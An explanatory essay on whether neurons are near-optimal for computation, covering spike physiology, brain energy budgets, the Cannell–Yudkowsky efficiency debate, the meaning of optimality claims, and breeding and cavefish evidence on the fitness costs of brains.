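# Are Neurons Near-Optimal for Computation? Natural Selection, Energy and the Efficiency of Brains

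## How neurons signal and why their efficiency is disputed

Neurons are the cells that carry and process signals in animal nervous systems. A human brain has fewer than 100 billion of them and runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. Are neurons close to the best computing elements that physics allows, and does their origin in natural selection give any reason to think so?

One reason to suspect that neurons are near-optimal is that natural selection has had so long to improve them. Nervous systems have existed for some 600 million years, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, and that seems long enough to perfect almost anything. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told the magazine that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals share the same basic circuit arrangement for vision, smell, navigation and the memory of events. When distant lineages arrive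 at the same design, biologists usually suspect that it has little room left for improvement. The brain's power use also looks impressively low. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy*, contrasts the brain's "mere 20 W" with the enormous computing resources that artificial intelligence often needs.

The other intuition, that neurons are poor components for a computer, comes from comparing them with transistors, the electrical switches that a modern chip contains by the billion. A neuron is salty fluid enclosed in a leaky membrane. Its fastest signals repeat about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. Signals also travel roughly a million times faster in a chip's wires than in nerve fibres, according to *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a long essay on the physical limits of brains and computers. The neuron's own switches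 are unreliable because they are single protein molecules, so small that ordinary thermal motion can flip them open or shut, and a change in voltage only changes the odds.

### One signal from start to finish

A neuron at rest keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, Byrne's chapter in an online neuroscience textbook, uses the standard example of a neuron whose inside is at about −60 millivolts relative to the fluid outside. Other types of neuron rest anywhere from −40 to −80 millivolts. The voltage comes from ions, which are electrically charged atoms. The cell contains a lot of potassium, the fluid outside contains a lot of sodium, and the resting membrane lets potassium through about a hundred times more easily than sodium. Some potassium therefore drifts out and leaves the inside negative, and the negative charge pulls potassium back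 until the two effects almost balance. Sodium's concentration and the voltage both push it inward, but the membrane lets very little through, so the resting cell stores energy like a charged battery.

A protein pore called a voltage-gated sodium channel discharges the battery. It stays shut at rest and opens when the voltage rises. Suppose that input from other cells raises the voltage inside the neuron from −60 to −45 millivolts, which Byrne's *Ionic Mechanisms of Action Potentials* uses as an example threshold. Some sodium channels open and sodium flows in. Its positive charge raises the voltage further, which opens more channels and lets in more sodium. In less than a millisecond, this feedback drives the voltage to around +40 millivolts. The voltage then falls because the sodium channels shut on their own and stay blocked for a time, while a slower set of potassium channels, also opened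 by the rise in voltage, lets potassium out. The potassium channels are also slow to close, so the voltage dips slightly below its resting level before recovering.

This pulse, which lasts about a millisecond, is called a spike, or action potential. It is all-or-none. An input below the threshold produces no spike, and a stronger input produces more spikes of the same height. Byrne compares it to a fuse, which burns no brighter when lit with a hotter match. After each spike, the blocked sodium channels take several milliseconds to recover, and at first no stimulus can trigger another spike. This pause limits how fast a neuron can fire. It also keeps the spike moving in one direction, because the membrane just behind it cannot fire again yet.

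The spike travels along the axon, a thin fibre that leads away from the cell body. Charge that enters at one patch of membrane spreads along the inside and lifts the next patch to threshold, so the axon rebuilds the spike at full height as it goes. A bare axon has to do this along its whole length, which takes time. Neighbouring support cells wrap many axons in an insulating layer called myelin. Current runs quickly beneath the insulation, and the axon rebuilds the spike only at gaps in the myelin. *Increased Conduction Velocity as a Result of Myelination* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) gives speeds of 0.5 to 10 metres a second for bare axons and up to 150 for myelinated ones.

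The axon's far end branches and forms synapses, the contact points with other cells. At most synapses, the signal crosses to the next cell chemically. The arriving spike opens calcium channels, and the calcium that enters makes small packets of a chemical transmitter empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter drifts across and attaches to receptor proteins on the other side, which causes ion channels there to open. Depending on the type of synapse, this either moves the receiving cell's voltage towards threshold or makes it harder to move there. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and people who compare brains with computers often count it as one operation. A single event usually shifts the voltage by far less than the 15 millivolts or so between rest and threshold, so the receiving neuron adds up many events, across its branching input fibres (the dendrites)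 and over time, before it fires.

In every step so far, ions flow the way that concentration and voltage already push them. The cell uses energy afterwards to move them back. A single spike lets in too little sodium to change the concentration inside the cell noticeably, as Byrne points out, but over many spikes the concentration differences that drive the flow would disappear. The sodium–potassium pump, a protein in the membrane, prevents this by pushing three sodium ions out and bringing two potassium ions in for each molecule of ATP it uses. ATP (adenosine triphosphate) carries usable energy in cells, which make it from glucose and oxygen. In the brain, an estimated 400 miles of fine blood vessels deliver both, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

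Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, cites round figures of a billion ATP molecules used per spike and a hundred thousand per transmission at one synapse. The pumps remove three sodium ions per ATP, so a billion molecules would be enough to pump out about three billion ions. The pumps also work when the neuron is silent, because ions leak through the resting membrane.

### The brain in numbers

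An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of a million is six orders of magnitude. Some standard figures for the brain are uncertain by a large fraction of an order of magnitude.

Even the number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the usual figures of 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses. The first figure comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reworked the statistics and found that four brains are only enough to place the average between about 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. This uncertainty matters little when the question is about factors of a thousand or a million, but it is a reason to treat the inputs with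 caution.

Synapses are harder to count. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) puts the total at 180 to 320 trillion, or a few thousand per neuron. The ratio is higher in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes a fragment of human cortex, half the size of a grain of rice, that contained about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, or more than 9,000 synapses per neuron.

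Neurons usually fire far below their maximum rate, partly because firing takes energy. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay on forecasting artificial intelligence, gives a maximum of perhaps 200 spikes a second for a typical neuron and 1,000 for a few rare types, such as those that bats use to echolocate. Sandberg estimates that a brain-wide average above about three spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the brain normally uses, and he assumes about one in his own rough calculations. At one spike a second, the synapse counts above imply a few hundred trillion synaptic events every second.

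Textbook speeds are also closer to the maximum than to the average. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured conduction in 17 people who had electrodes in their brains for clinical monitoring. They stimulated the brain electrically and timed the signals along four major bundles of fibres. Most connections were slow and a few were fast. A signal takes a tenth of a second to travel 10 centimetres at 1 metre a second, and a thousandth of a second at 100 metres a second.

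Thicker axons conduct signals faster. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) examined long-distance fibres in human brains under the electron microscope and found inner diameters from 0.16 to 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Most were near the thin end of that range. *Optimization of electron microscopy for human brains with long-term fixation* reports that more than 70 per cent of axons in tissue from beneath one region of the cortex measured between 0.25 and 0.75 micrometres. According to *White matter fiber bundles enable robust conduction and time-critical signaling*, thin fibres use little energy and carry less urgent signals, while larger brains also have a small proportion of giant axons that partly make up for the longer distances.

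The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Quanta Magazine puts the share near 50 per cent for infants, and Scientific American puts it at 65 per cent for newborns. Levy and Calvert (2020) explain in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* that the commonly quoted 20 watts is the energy in the glucose available to the brain, and less than that reaches the neurons as ATP. Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist, told Richardson (2019), in an interview for the website BrainFacts, that the brain uses so much energy because processing and transmitting information through electrical signals takes a lot of it.

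### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection occurs when organisms have heritable differences that affect how many offspring they leave. Biologists call an organism's expected reproductive success its fitness. Variants that raise fitness tend to become more common over generations, and those that lower it tend to disappear. New variants come from mutations, which are random with respect to what the animal needs and modify an existing design rather than starting from scratch. Selection acts on neurons only as parts of whole animals. A mutation that slightly reduces the energy each spike uses will tend to spread if the animals that carry it leave more descendants, perhaps because they can survive on less food. It will tend to disappear if it also slows their escape from predators enough to cancel that benefit.

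### Who disagrees with whom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, argues that neurons compute inefficiently. In his 2021 essay, he writes that "biology is simply not that efficient", especially at complicated things that evolved recently. His main evidence is ion pumping. Each stretch of axon and dendrite has to pump thousands of ions to be ready for the next spike, so he estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the minimum energy physically required at the brain's temperature. He also thinks the brain's "software" falls well short of the best possible.

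Jacob Cannell reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the hardware. He compares the brain with the best practical computer that loses its signal energy at every step, as brains and present-day chips do. By that measure, he thinks the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the energy limit for a machine of its size. He regards its slowness as a good use of a fixed energy budget. Both writers care about the answer because it indicates how far computer hardware could surpass the brain. If the brain is already near the practical limits, a computer that matches it will have used up most of the available improvement, but if the brain is six orders of magnitude short, much more improvement will still be possible.

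Neuroscientists mostly want to know why neurons have the form they do, and they explain it largely by the need to save energy and space. Laughlin and Peter Sterling drew many of the field's findings together into a set of principles of brain design, according to *Brain power* (2021) by Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania. Balasubramanian himself explains the thinness of axons as a way to save space and energy. In *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* (2013), Laughlin calls neurons "feeble" and attributes the brain's peculiar style of computing to the need to work effectively with them.

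William Levy and Victoria Calvert go furthest in treating the neuron as optimal. They start from the premise that "Darwinian evolution tends to produce energy-efficient outcomes" and look for the kind of computation that would give the most information per unit of energy, measured in bits per joule. They also say that, from the simplest physical viewpoint, a neuron's computation uses about a hundred million times more energy than the minimum possible. They see no contradiction, because by "optimal" they mean the best a neuron can do under explicit constraints, including the energy needed to send its results to other cells.

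## What it means to call a neuron near-optimal

Levy and Calvert can call the neuron optimal despite its enormous energy use because "optimal" means very little on its own. A claim of optimality needs a measure (optimal at what?), a set of alternatives (better than which other designs?) and a relative weight for each resource (how much energy is saving a millisecond worth?). The same neuron can look excellent or terrible depending on these choices, and part of the disagreement between Cannell and Yudkowsky comes from making them differently.

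### Optimal at what?

Cannell starts *Brain Efficiency* by listing several measures of efficiency. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, and spatial efficiency is the number of operations per cubic millimetre. Speed is the delay in performing an important task. Circuit efficiency depends on how many parts and steps a basic computation needs, and learning efficiency depends on how many observations it takes to learn a circuit that efficient. He also lists software efficiency, which is how well the learned methods suit the tasks that matter, but leaves it out of his analysis. That is a large omission if the question is about whole brains, because Yudkowsky's complaint is partly about software.

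Reliability belongs on the list too, because it takes energy. Cannell estimates that the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire is about ten times higher for reliable signalling than for unreliable signalling. Levy and Calvert prefer bits per joule, which measures information and so doesn't require deciding how many computer operations a synaptic event is equivalent to. Success at a task, such as catching prey or locating a sound, is the measure closest to what selection acts on, but it is hard to determine how much any one cell contributes to it.

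The same brain can be near-optimal by one of these measures and far from optimal by another. Cannell thinks the brain is near the energy limit for its size, but also that its radius is probably ten times larger than strictly necessary, and perhaps a hundred times. He has reasons for excusing the extra size, but someone could still quote him accurately to support either the claim that the brain is near its limits or the claim that it is nowhere near them.

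### Better than what?

The widest set of alternatives contains anything that physics allows, including machines that nobody knows how to build. Yudkowsky's comparison with the thermodynamic limit uses this set. A narrower set contains whatever living cells could build out of proteins, fatty membranes and salt water, at body temperature, using energy from food. The narrowest contains only the designs that existing animals could reach by small steps, each of which must leave an animal that survives and breeds.

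A neuron can be close to the best design that evolution could reach and still be far worse than the best that physics allows. Suppose that no available mutation would make a certain axon faster without also making it thicker and increasing its energy use. That axon is doing as well as its ancestry permits, but a metal wire would still be far faster. Neurons near the physical limit would also be near the evolutionary one, but evidence that evolution has run out of small improvements doesn't show what an engineer could do with other materials.

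Cannell compares the brain with a different set of alternatives, conventional computers that lose their signal energy at each step. He estimates a gap of about one order of magnitude if the alternatives must be the same size as the brain, which grows to "a few" orders of magnitude if they can be smaller, with shorter wires.

### Local, global and Pareto optima

A design is locally optimal if no small change improves it, and globally optimal if no other design in the set is better, however different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, an article on how much of evolution natural selection explains, calls a trait locally optimal if it beats any alternative that does not require "redefining" the organism.

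Natural selection gives us reason to expect local optima at most. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette compares selection to everyone trying to become richer. Their trying doesn't explain why the rich are rich, because the poor were trying too. Perhaps the poor are richer than they would otherwise have been, but where people end up depends on where they started and what happened to them on the way. Selection likewise tends to increase fitness within one particular history. Brette adds that if it led to the best of all possible organisms, there would hardly be so many species.

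All this assumes that one number can rank the designs. When several measures matter at once, researchers often use a weaker standard from economics. A design is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. These designs form the Pareto front, and Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Optimization*, recommend comparing real neurons with it.

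In this invented example, three designs for a signalling cell differ in energy used per signal, delay in milliseconds and volume. The last three columns give each design's total burden on an animal under different conditions. The total is the sum of energy, delay and volume, with the resource in shortest supply given a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1.

| Design | Energy | Delay | Volume | Cost when food is scarce | Cost when predators are close | Cost when space is tight |
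|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 2 | 20 | 8 | 48 | 210 | 102 |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 12 | 114 | 42 | 132 |
| Compact | 6 | 10 | 3 | 73 | 109 | 46 |

All three designs are Pareto-optimal, since each beats the other two at something. But for an animal with predators close by, the thrifty design has a total penalty of 210 (2 for energy, 200 for delay and 8 for volume), five times that of the fast design. If the animal's escape signal has to arrive within 5 milliseconds, the thrifty and compact designs are useless to it, however little energy or volume they use. Pareto analysis rules out a cell with energy 7, delay 12 and volume 4, because the compact design dominates it, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining designs is best.

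### What a millisecond is worth

For real animals, the relative value of energy and time comes from their effects on reproduction. *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, by McNamara, Houston and Collins, uses reproductive value as a common currency for comparing an animal's possible actions. Applied to neurons, this approach would value a joule by the offspring it could otherwise help produce, and a millisecond by the offspring an animal loses by reacting late. These values must differ between species, and between cells in one animal.

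The squid's giant axon is a good example because it carries the signal for an escape reflex. The physiologist Alan Hodgkin, whom Brette cites, estimated that it fires at most a few times a minute on average. At that rate, spikes let in only about 1/300 as much sodium as ordinary leakage does, so the energy a spike uses hardly matters to the squid, while a slow escape could kill it.

In 1975 Hodgkin asked what density of sodium channels would make this axon conduct fastest. Extra channels let in more current, but each one also adds to the charge needed to change the membrane's voltage by a given amount, so beyond some density they slow the spike down. His predicted density was of the same order of magnitude as the measured one. He also found that a broad range of densities gives almost the top speed. This makes "near-optimal" also ambiguous between speed and density, because an axon could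 conduct at very close to the best speed with a channel density some way from the best. A less important factor, such as energy use, could then determine the exact density.

In simulations, too, which network is better depends entirely on how much saving energy matters relative to accuracy. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* describes networks of simulated neurons that learned to recognise handwritten digits, some of them trained with a penalty for using energy. The networks without the penalty got 1.83 per cent of the test digits wrong, and those with it got 2.41 per cent. Heavier penalties produced fewer spikes and more errors.

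### Can a trade-off excuse anything?

A biologist who can choose the measure, the alternatives and how to weigh competing demands after looking at the animal can make almost any trait look optimal. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this objection in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), their attack on what they called the adaptationist programme. They complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits, invent an adaptive story for each one, and explain any apparent imperfection as a compromise between competing demands, so that it too counts as a result of adaptation. Applied to neurons, this reasoning would explain a slow axon as saving energy, an axon that uses a lot of energy as gaining speed, and an axon that is slow and also uses a lot of energy as gaining reliability.

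John Maynard Smith, one of the main users of optimality models in biology, outlined a defence of them in 1978. An optimality model assumes a set of constraints, and selection explains the trait within them. In 1990 he and Geoffrey Parker wrote that these models are meant to test biologists' understanding of the constraints, not to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions. If a prediction fails, the modeller learns that the chosen measure or the assumed constraints were wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker and Maynard Smith also thought that many genetic obstacles to optimality are temporary, because new mutations eventually remove them.

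This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it does little to show that neurons are near-optimal. If researchers always respond to a failed prediction with a new list of constraints, no result can count against optimality itself. A run of successful models then shows that optimality is a productive assumption, which is weaker than showing that evolution usually finds the best design available.

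The objection is also much weaker when a model predicts a number, as Hodgkin's did. His prediction worked less well for other axons, and he suggested that speed mattered less there and energy perhaps more. Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of adjustment, but physiologists can test Hodgkin's suggestion because they can separately measure how often an axon fires.

Brette accepts much of the criticism but thinks it would be a pity to give up optimality, because it accounts for a lot of data with few assumptions. He sees the difficulty as one of specification, because evolutionary theory establishes that survival and reproduction matter but not how they translate into the properties of an axon. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, is more sceptical. Kim argues that neuroscientists can interpret any observation as the optimum of some cost function, and if no known function fits, they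 can always say that nobody has thought of the right one yet. If a neural code looks wasteful because it repeats itself, for instance, they can interpret the repetition as protection against noise. Kim applies the same standard to the opposing side, since any feature can also be attributed to some earlier accident. Choosing between the two kinds of explanation therefore requires further evidence about the particular case.

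### Measuring the distance to a Pareto front

One way to limit the freedom is to work out the whole front first and then see where real neurons fall. Chandrasekhar and Navlakha (2019), in *Neural arbors are Pareto optimal*, did this for 14,145 arbors, the branching trees that axons and dendrites form, from many species and brain regions. They gave each tree two scores. The wiring cost W is the total length of its branches, and the conduction delay D is the sum of the path lengths between the cell body and every synapse. They then looked for the tree that minimises

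αW + (1 − α)D

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the price of wire relative to delay. At α = 1 only wire matters, and the best tree shares branches wherever it can, even if some signals have to take a detour. At α = 0 only delay matters, and a separate straight line runs from the cell body to each synapse. Finding the exact optimum is impractical for large trees, so Chandrasekhar and Navlakha used an algorithm that adds one synapse at a time by the cheapest connection, and repeated the process for values of α across the whole range. Most real arbors lay on or very close to the resulting front, and they were much closer than trees from three simple procedures that do not try to minimise either cost.

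The result is impressive, but the researchers compared each arbor only with other ways of connecting the same cell body to the same synapses, and they had to assume that the synapses were evenly spread along the arbor. A neuron could therefore get a perfect score even if its synapses were in wasteful places or it had far more of them than it needed. The researchers also used path length as a proxy for delay, which ignores the axon's thickness and myelin. They did not specify α in advance for each cell, so an arbor could fall anywhere on the front and still pass. However, α differed enough between some types of arbor, such as axons and dendrites, to tell them apart, which suggests that α is related to the arbor's function.

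A smaller study shows how much a second measure can change the verdict. *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation* (Budd and colleagues, 2010) compared 19 axons in the cortex with artificial trees. The axons used about 10 to 20 per cent more length than necessary, according to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, so on wire alone they were mildly wasteful. But the extra length made the routes to the synapses substantially shorter, a trade-off visible in the anatomy. Most routes were less than twice the minimum length.

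The hardest case to interpret is a study of hearing. In *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*, Remme, Rinzel and Schreiber (2018) modelled cells in the mammalian brainstem that locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. These cells respond to differences of tens of microseconds (millionths of a second). They measured the model's performance by how much its firing rate dropped when the sound reached one ear half a millisecond before the other, and varied the length of its two dendrites from 5 to 400 micrometres. Energy use rose steadily with length, while performance peaked at about 150 to 190 micrometres and then fell steeply. Real dendrites are about 150 micrometres long, at the end of the best range that uses the least energy. Overall, the cells seem to operate close to the Pareto front, where performance can't improve without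 using more energy.

But in the model, small cells with no dendrites, like those in birds, could also perform well with drastically less energy. Remme and colleagues conclude that mammalian cells must face additional constraints, including the way they connect to the rest of their circuit. They may be right, but mammals may instead be stuck at a local optimum while birds have the better design, and the model's results fit both explanations. Pallasdies and colleagues describe the general problem that when a neuron is not on the front, it may not be optimal, or the analysis may have left out something that matters.

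Tests of optimality can also give false positives. Some researchers infer the trade-offs from measured traits instead of modelling them. If animals compromise between two goals, their traits should fall along a line between two kinds of specialist, and with three goals they should fill a triangle. But traits can also line up for other reasons, such as common ancestry. The usual statistical test doesn't account for this, because it compares the data with a shuffled version in which the traits are independent, and so it detects triangles too often.

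### What a testable claim has to include

*Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) distinguishes the claim that selection was an important cause of a trait from the claim that selection was the only important cause and made the trait optimal. The first claim can be true when the second is false. For example, if the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version, so the best trait can never spread to the whole population, however strongly selection favours it.

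Orzack and Sober say that supporting the stronger claim requires comparing a model that contains only selection with one that adds other influences, such as chance or developmental constraints. The selection-only model has to predict actual quantities accurately, and equally well for different individuals in the population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they searched the literature extensively and found only four analyses with the necessary assessments. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out a weakness in this test. The two models usually differ in complexity, and a more complex model tends to fit better whether or not it is closer to the truth.

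A testable claim that a neuron is near-optimal should therefore specify the measure, the alternatives and the source of the weights given to energy and other factors before anyone compares it with the data. It should also state how close to the optimum counts as near, and what a rival explanation predicts. For example, a claim about sodium channels might be that, among axons that differ from the squid's giant axon only in channel density, none conducts more than 10 per cent faster (an illustrative figure), and that axons that fire more often have fewer channels than would maximise speed, because each spike uses energy. The rival explanation is that related species inherited their channel densities from a common ancestor and selection has hardly changed them since. If so, closely related species should have similar densities, and firing rate should add little to predictions based on ancestry.

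## Why selection for reproduction is not selection for intelligence

Natural selection favours intelligence (here, the ability to learn and to solve new problems) only when it increases fitness. Selection has therefore not necessarily favoured better minds throughout 600 million years of evolution. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* notes that most animals learn only moderately well and lists three possible reasons. Selection may not favour better learning, animals may lack the heritable variation that selection needs, or the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits.

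The idea that learning can cost too much leads to a more general argument about brains:

1. Selection tends to raise fitness.
2. Intelligence adds to fitness only through what it does for survival and reproduction, such as finding food or avoiding predators.
3. Neural tissue is costly. It uses energy, takes time to grow and can put an animal or its mother at risk.
4. Each extra neuron tends to bring less benefit than the one before, while its cost stays about the same.

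If all four are true, selection stops enlarging the brain when one more neuron would hurt the animal's reproduction as much as help it, even if more neurons would make the animal more intelligent.

The first two premises are close to definitions. The fourth premise's claim about the drawbacks of extra neurons has good support, at least for energy use. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. The claim about benefits is less certain, because the value of another neuron depends on what the animal does with it. Extra neurons might help little until there were enough of them for a new ability, such as language, and then help a great deal. A lineage could then stay at a local optimum with a small brain, even though a much larger one would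 give higher fitness.

### A model of brain size

Let n be the number of neurons in a brain, in millions, and let W be the brain's net contribution to fitness:

W(n) = a ln n − cn

The first term is the benefit. It uses the natural logarithm, so each doubling of brain size adds the same amount, 0.69a, where a measures how much intelligence helps an animal with that way of life. The second term is the fitness lost, where c is the loss per million neurons from energy use, growth time and risk combined.

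Adding neurons brings in benefit at the rate a/n and adds cost at the rate c. The two are equal when

n = a/c

Below that size a larger brain raises fitness, and above it a larger brain lowers fitness. In this invented example a is 100:

| Cost per million neurons (c) | Neurons (n, millions) | Benefit (a ln n) | Total cost (cn) | Net fitness (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (optimum) | 461 | 100 | 361 |
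| 1 | 200 (too many) | 530 | 200 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 200 (optimum) | 530 | 100 | 430 |
| 2 | 50 (optimum) | 391 | 100 | 291 |

If ability rises with the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, it is still rising at the number that maximizes reproductive success. If each million neurons also reduces reproductive success by 1 unit, an animal with 200 million neurons is cleverer than one with 100 million but leaves fewer descendants, because the extra neurons add 69 units and subtract 100. If that reduction per neuron halves, the optimal number of neurons doubles.

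The total energy use is the same at all three optima, because cn always equals a. An animal with economical neurons has more of them and uses as much energy on them in total as an animal with wasteful ones. This equality depends on the benefit rising with the logarithm of n. If the benefit rose with the square root of n instead, halving the energy each neuron uses would double the total. In both cases, we can't tell from the total how economical the neurons are, so the human brain's 20 per cent share of the body's energy is not by itself evidence that neurons are wasteful or efficient.

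### Breeding for brains and for learning

The model predicts that animals could be more intelligent than they are, but that making them so would harm them in some other way. Breeding experiments can test both predictions because the experimenter chooses parents for their brain size or learning ability, regardless of other harms.

The best-known experiment of this kind used guppies, small freshwater fish. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their interpretation of it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. They could weigh a fish's brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then used the parents' brains to decide which offspring to keep. According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, they started with three groups of 75 pairs. From each group they bred one line for heavier brains relative to body length and another for lighter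 ones.

After two generations the lines differed by about 9 per cent in relative brain size. Large-brained females were better at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. Large-brained females also grew more slowly for their first ten weeks. The balance can change with the surroundings. *The quick are the dead*, a study of learning and survival in pheasants, reports that large-brained fish survived better when housed with predators. In the model, predators would raise *a*.

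The evidence for the costs is stronger than the evidence that larger brains made the fish more intelligent. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the learning result, and Kotrschal and colleagues wrote their defence in response. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. The study tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that large-brained and small-brained fish used the same learning strategies. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

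Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected for learning directly, which avoids the question of what brain size measures. They offered fruit flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both flavours without quinine, and they bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more offspring, and after about 15 generations the populations had become markedly better at this task. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) reports that larvae from these populations did worse than larvae from unselected populations when competing with another strain for limited food. Crossing the selected populations with each other did not remove the disadvantage, so inbreeding was not the cause. The larvae had this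 disadvantage whether or not they had to learn anything.

Later experiments found the same trade-off. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolß and colleagues report that flies bred for better learning had 15 per cent shorter lifespans than unselected flies. Other flies, bred for long life, learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that populations also evolved weaker learning as they adapted to poor food.

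These results rule out a lack of heritable variation as the reason these flies don't learn better, since a few generations of breeding improved their learning. But better learning doesn't always bring large disadvantages. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with unselected wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs. The only sign of a disadvantage was that the wasps gradually lost their faster learning once the experimenters stopped selecting for it. However, the wasps lived in comfortable laboratory conditions, where a disadvantage that appears only when food is short would be easy to miss.

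### The cost of vision in a cave

Cavefish offer a test outside the laboratory, because vision has no benefit in darkness but still uses energy. The Mexican tetra has eyes in surface rivers, but several populations in dark caves have lost them. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated how much energy the surface fish use for vision. They kept eyes and brains in artificial spinal fluid and measured how much oxygen the tissue used, according to Gizmodo. The eyes and the optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes vision, accounted for 15 per cent of resting energy use in a 1-gram fish. The share was 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish, because eyes and brain make up a smaller proportion of a larger fish.

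For a cavefish, the model's *a* for vision is zero, so the best number of visual neurons is also zero. Moran was too confident in saying that the fish lost their eyes "without a doubt" because of the energy vision requires. Few studies have checked whether the caves are short of food, according to *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, and Breder, perhaps the most experienced observer of these fish in caves, doubted that food was scarce. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes another cave fish that has lost its eyes but senses its surroundings with electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. An animal that can use this much energy for sensing is probably not starving. The researchers think its eyes more likely degenerated by chance, once selection no longer preserved them.

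Even so, other evidence suggests that selection favoured saving energy in the Mexican tetra. Surface fish use more energy during what would be daytime, even in constant darkness, but cavefish don't. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), Moran, Softley and Warrant calculated that losing this rhythm cuts the cavefish's energy use by 27 per cent.

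In both cases the fish save energy by doing less. Losing an eye reduces the energy the animal needs, but it doesn't make the remaining neurons more efficient.

### How primates pay for their brains

The brain uses 3 to 4 per cent of resting energy in most mammals, about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes, and 20 to 25 per cent in adult humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Human ancestors must have found some way to meet the brain's greater demand for energy.

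The expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, is that a smaller gut offset the energy used by our ancestors' larger brains. *Brains and guts in human evolution* points out that brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, yet mammals with relatively large brains do not use relatively more energy at rest, so some other organ must be using less. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. With better food, a smaller gut would have been enough.

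Tests of this hypothesis have given mixed results, supporting it in fish but not in mammals. The guppy experiment supports it, and *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) reports that among cichlid fishes from Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains have smaller guts. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found that larger brains did not go with smaller guts or any other smaller expensive organ (described in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016). Navarrete's data suggested a trade-off between brain size and body fat instead.

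The first test within humans was inconclusive. In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry. They measured the heart, liver, kidneys, spleen and muscles, but not the gut, which moves too much to scan easily. They estimated that greater investment in the brain reduced investment in these tissues (an effect of −0.41), but the uncertainty ranged from −1.13 to 0.23, which includes zero.

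Brains can require a lot of energy even though the predicted trade-off between brain size and gut size failed in mammals. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes how animals can instead support a larger brain by taking in more energy overall. They can also grow slowly or have fewer young. The argument about marginal increases in brain size requires only that animals meet the extra energy demand somehow, and different lineages may do so in different ways.

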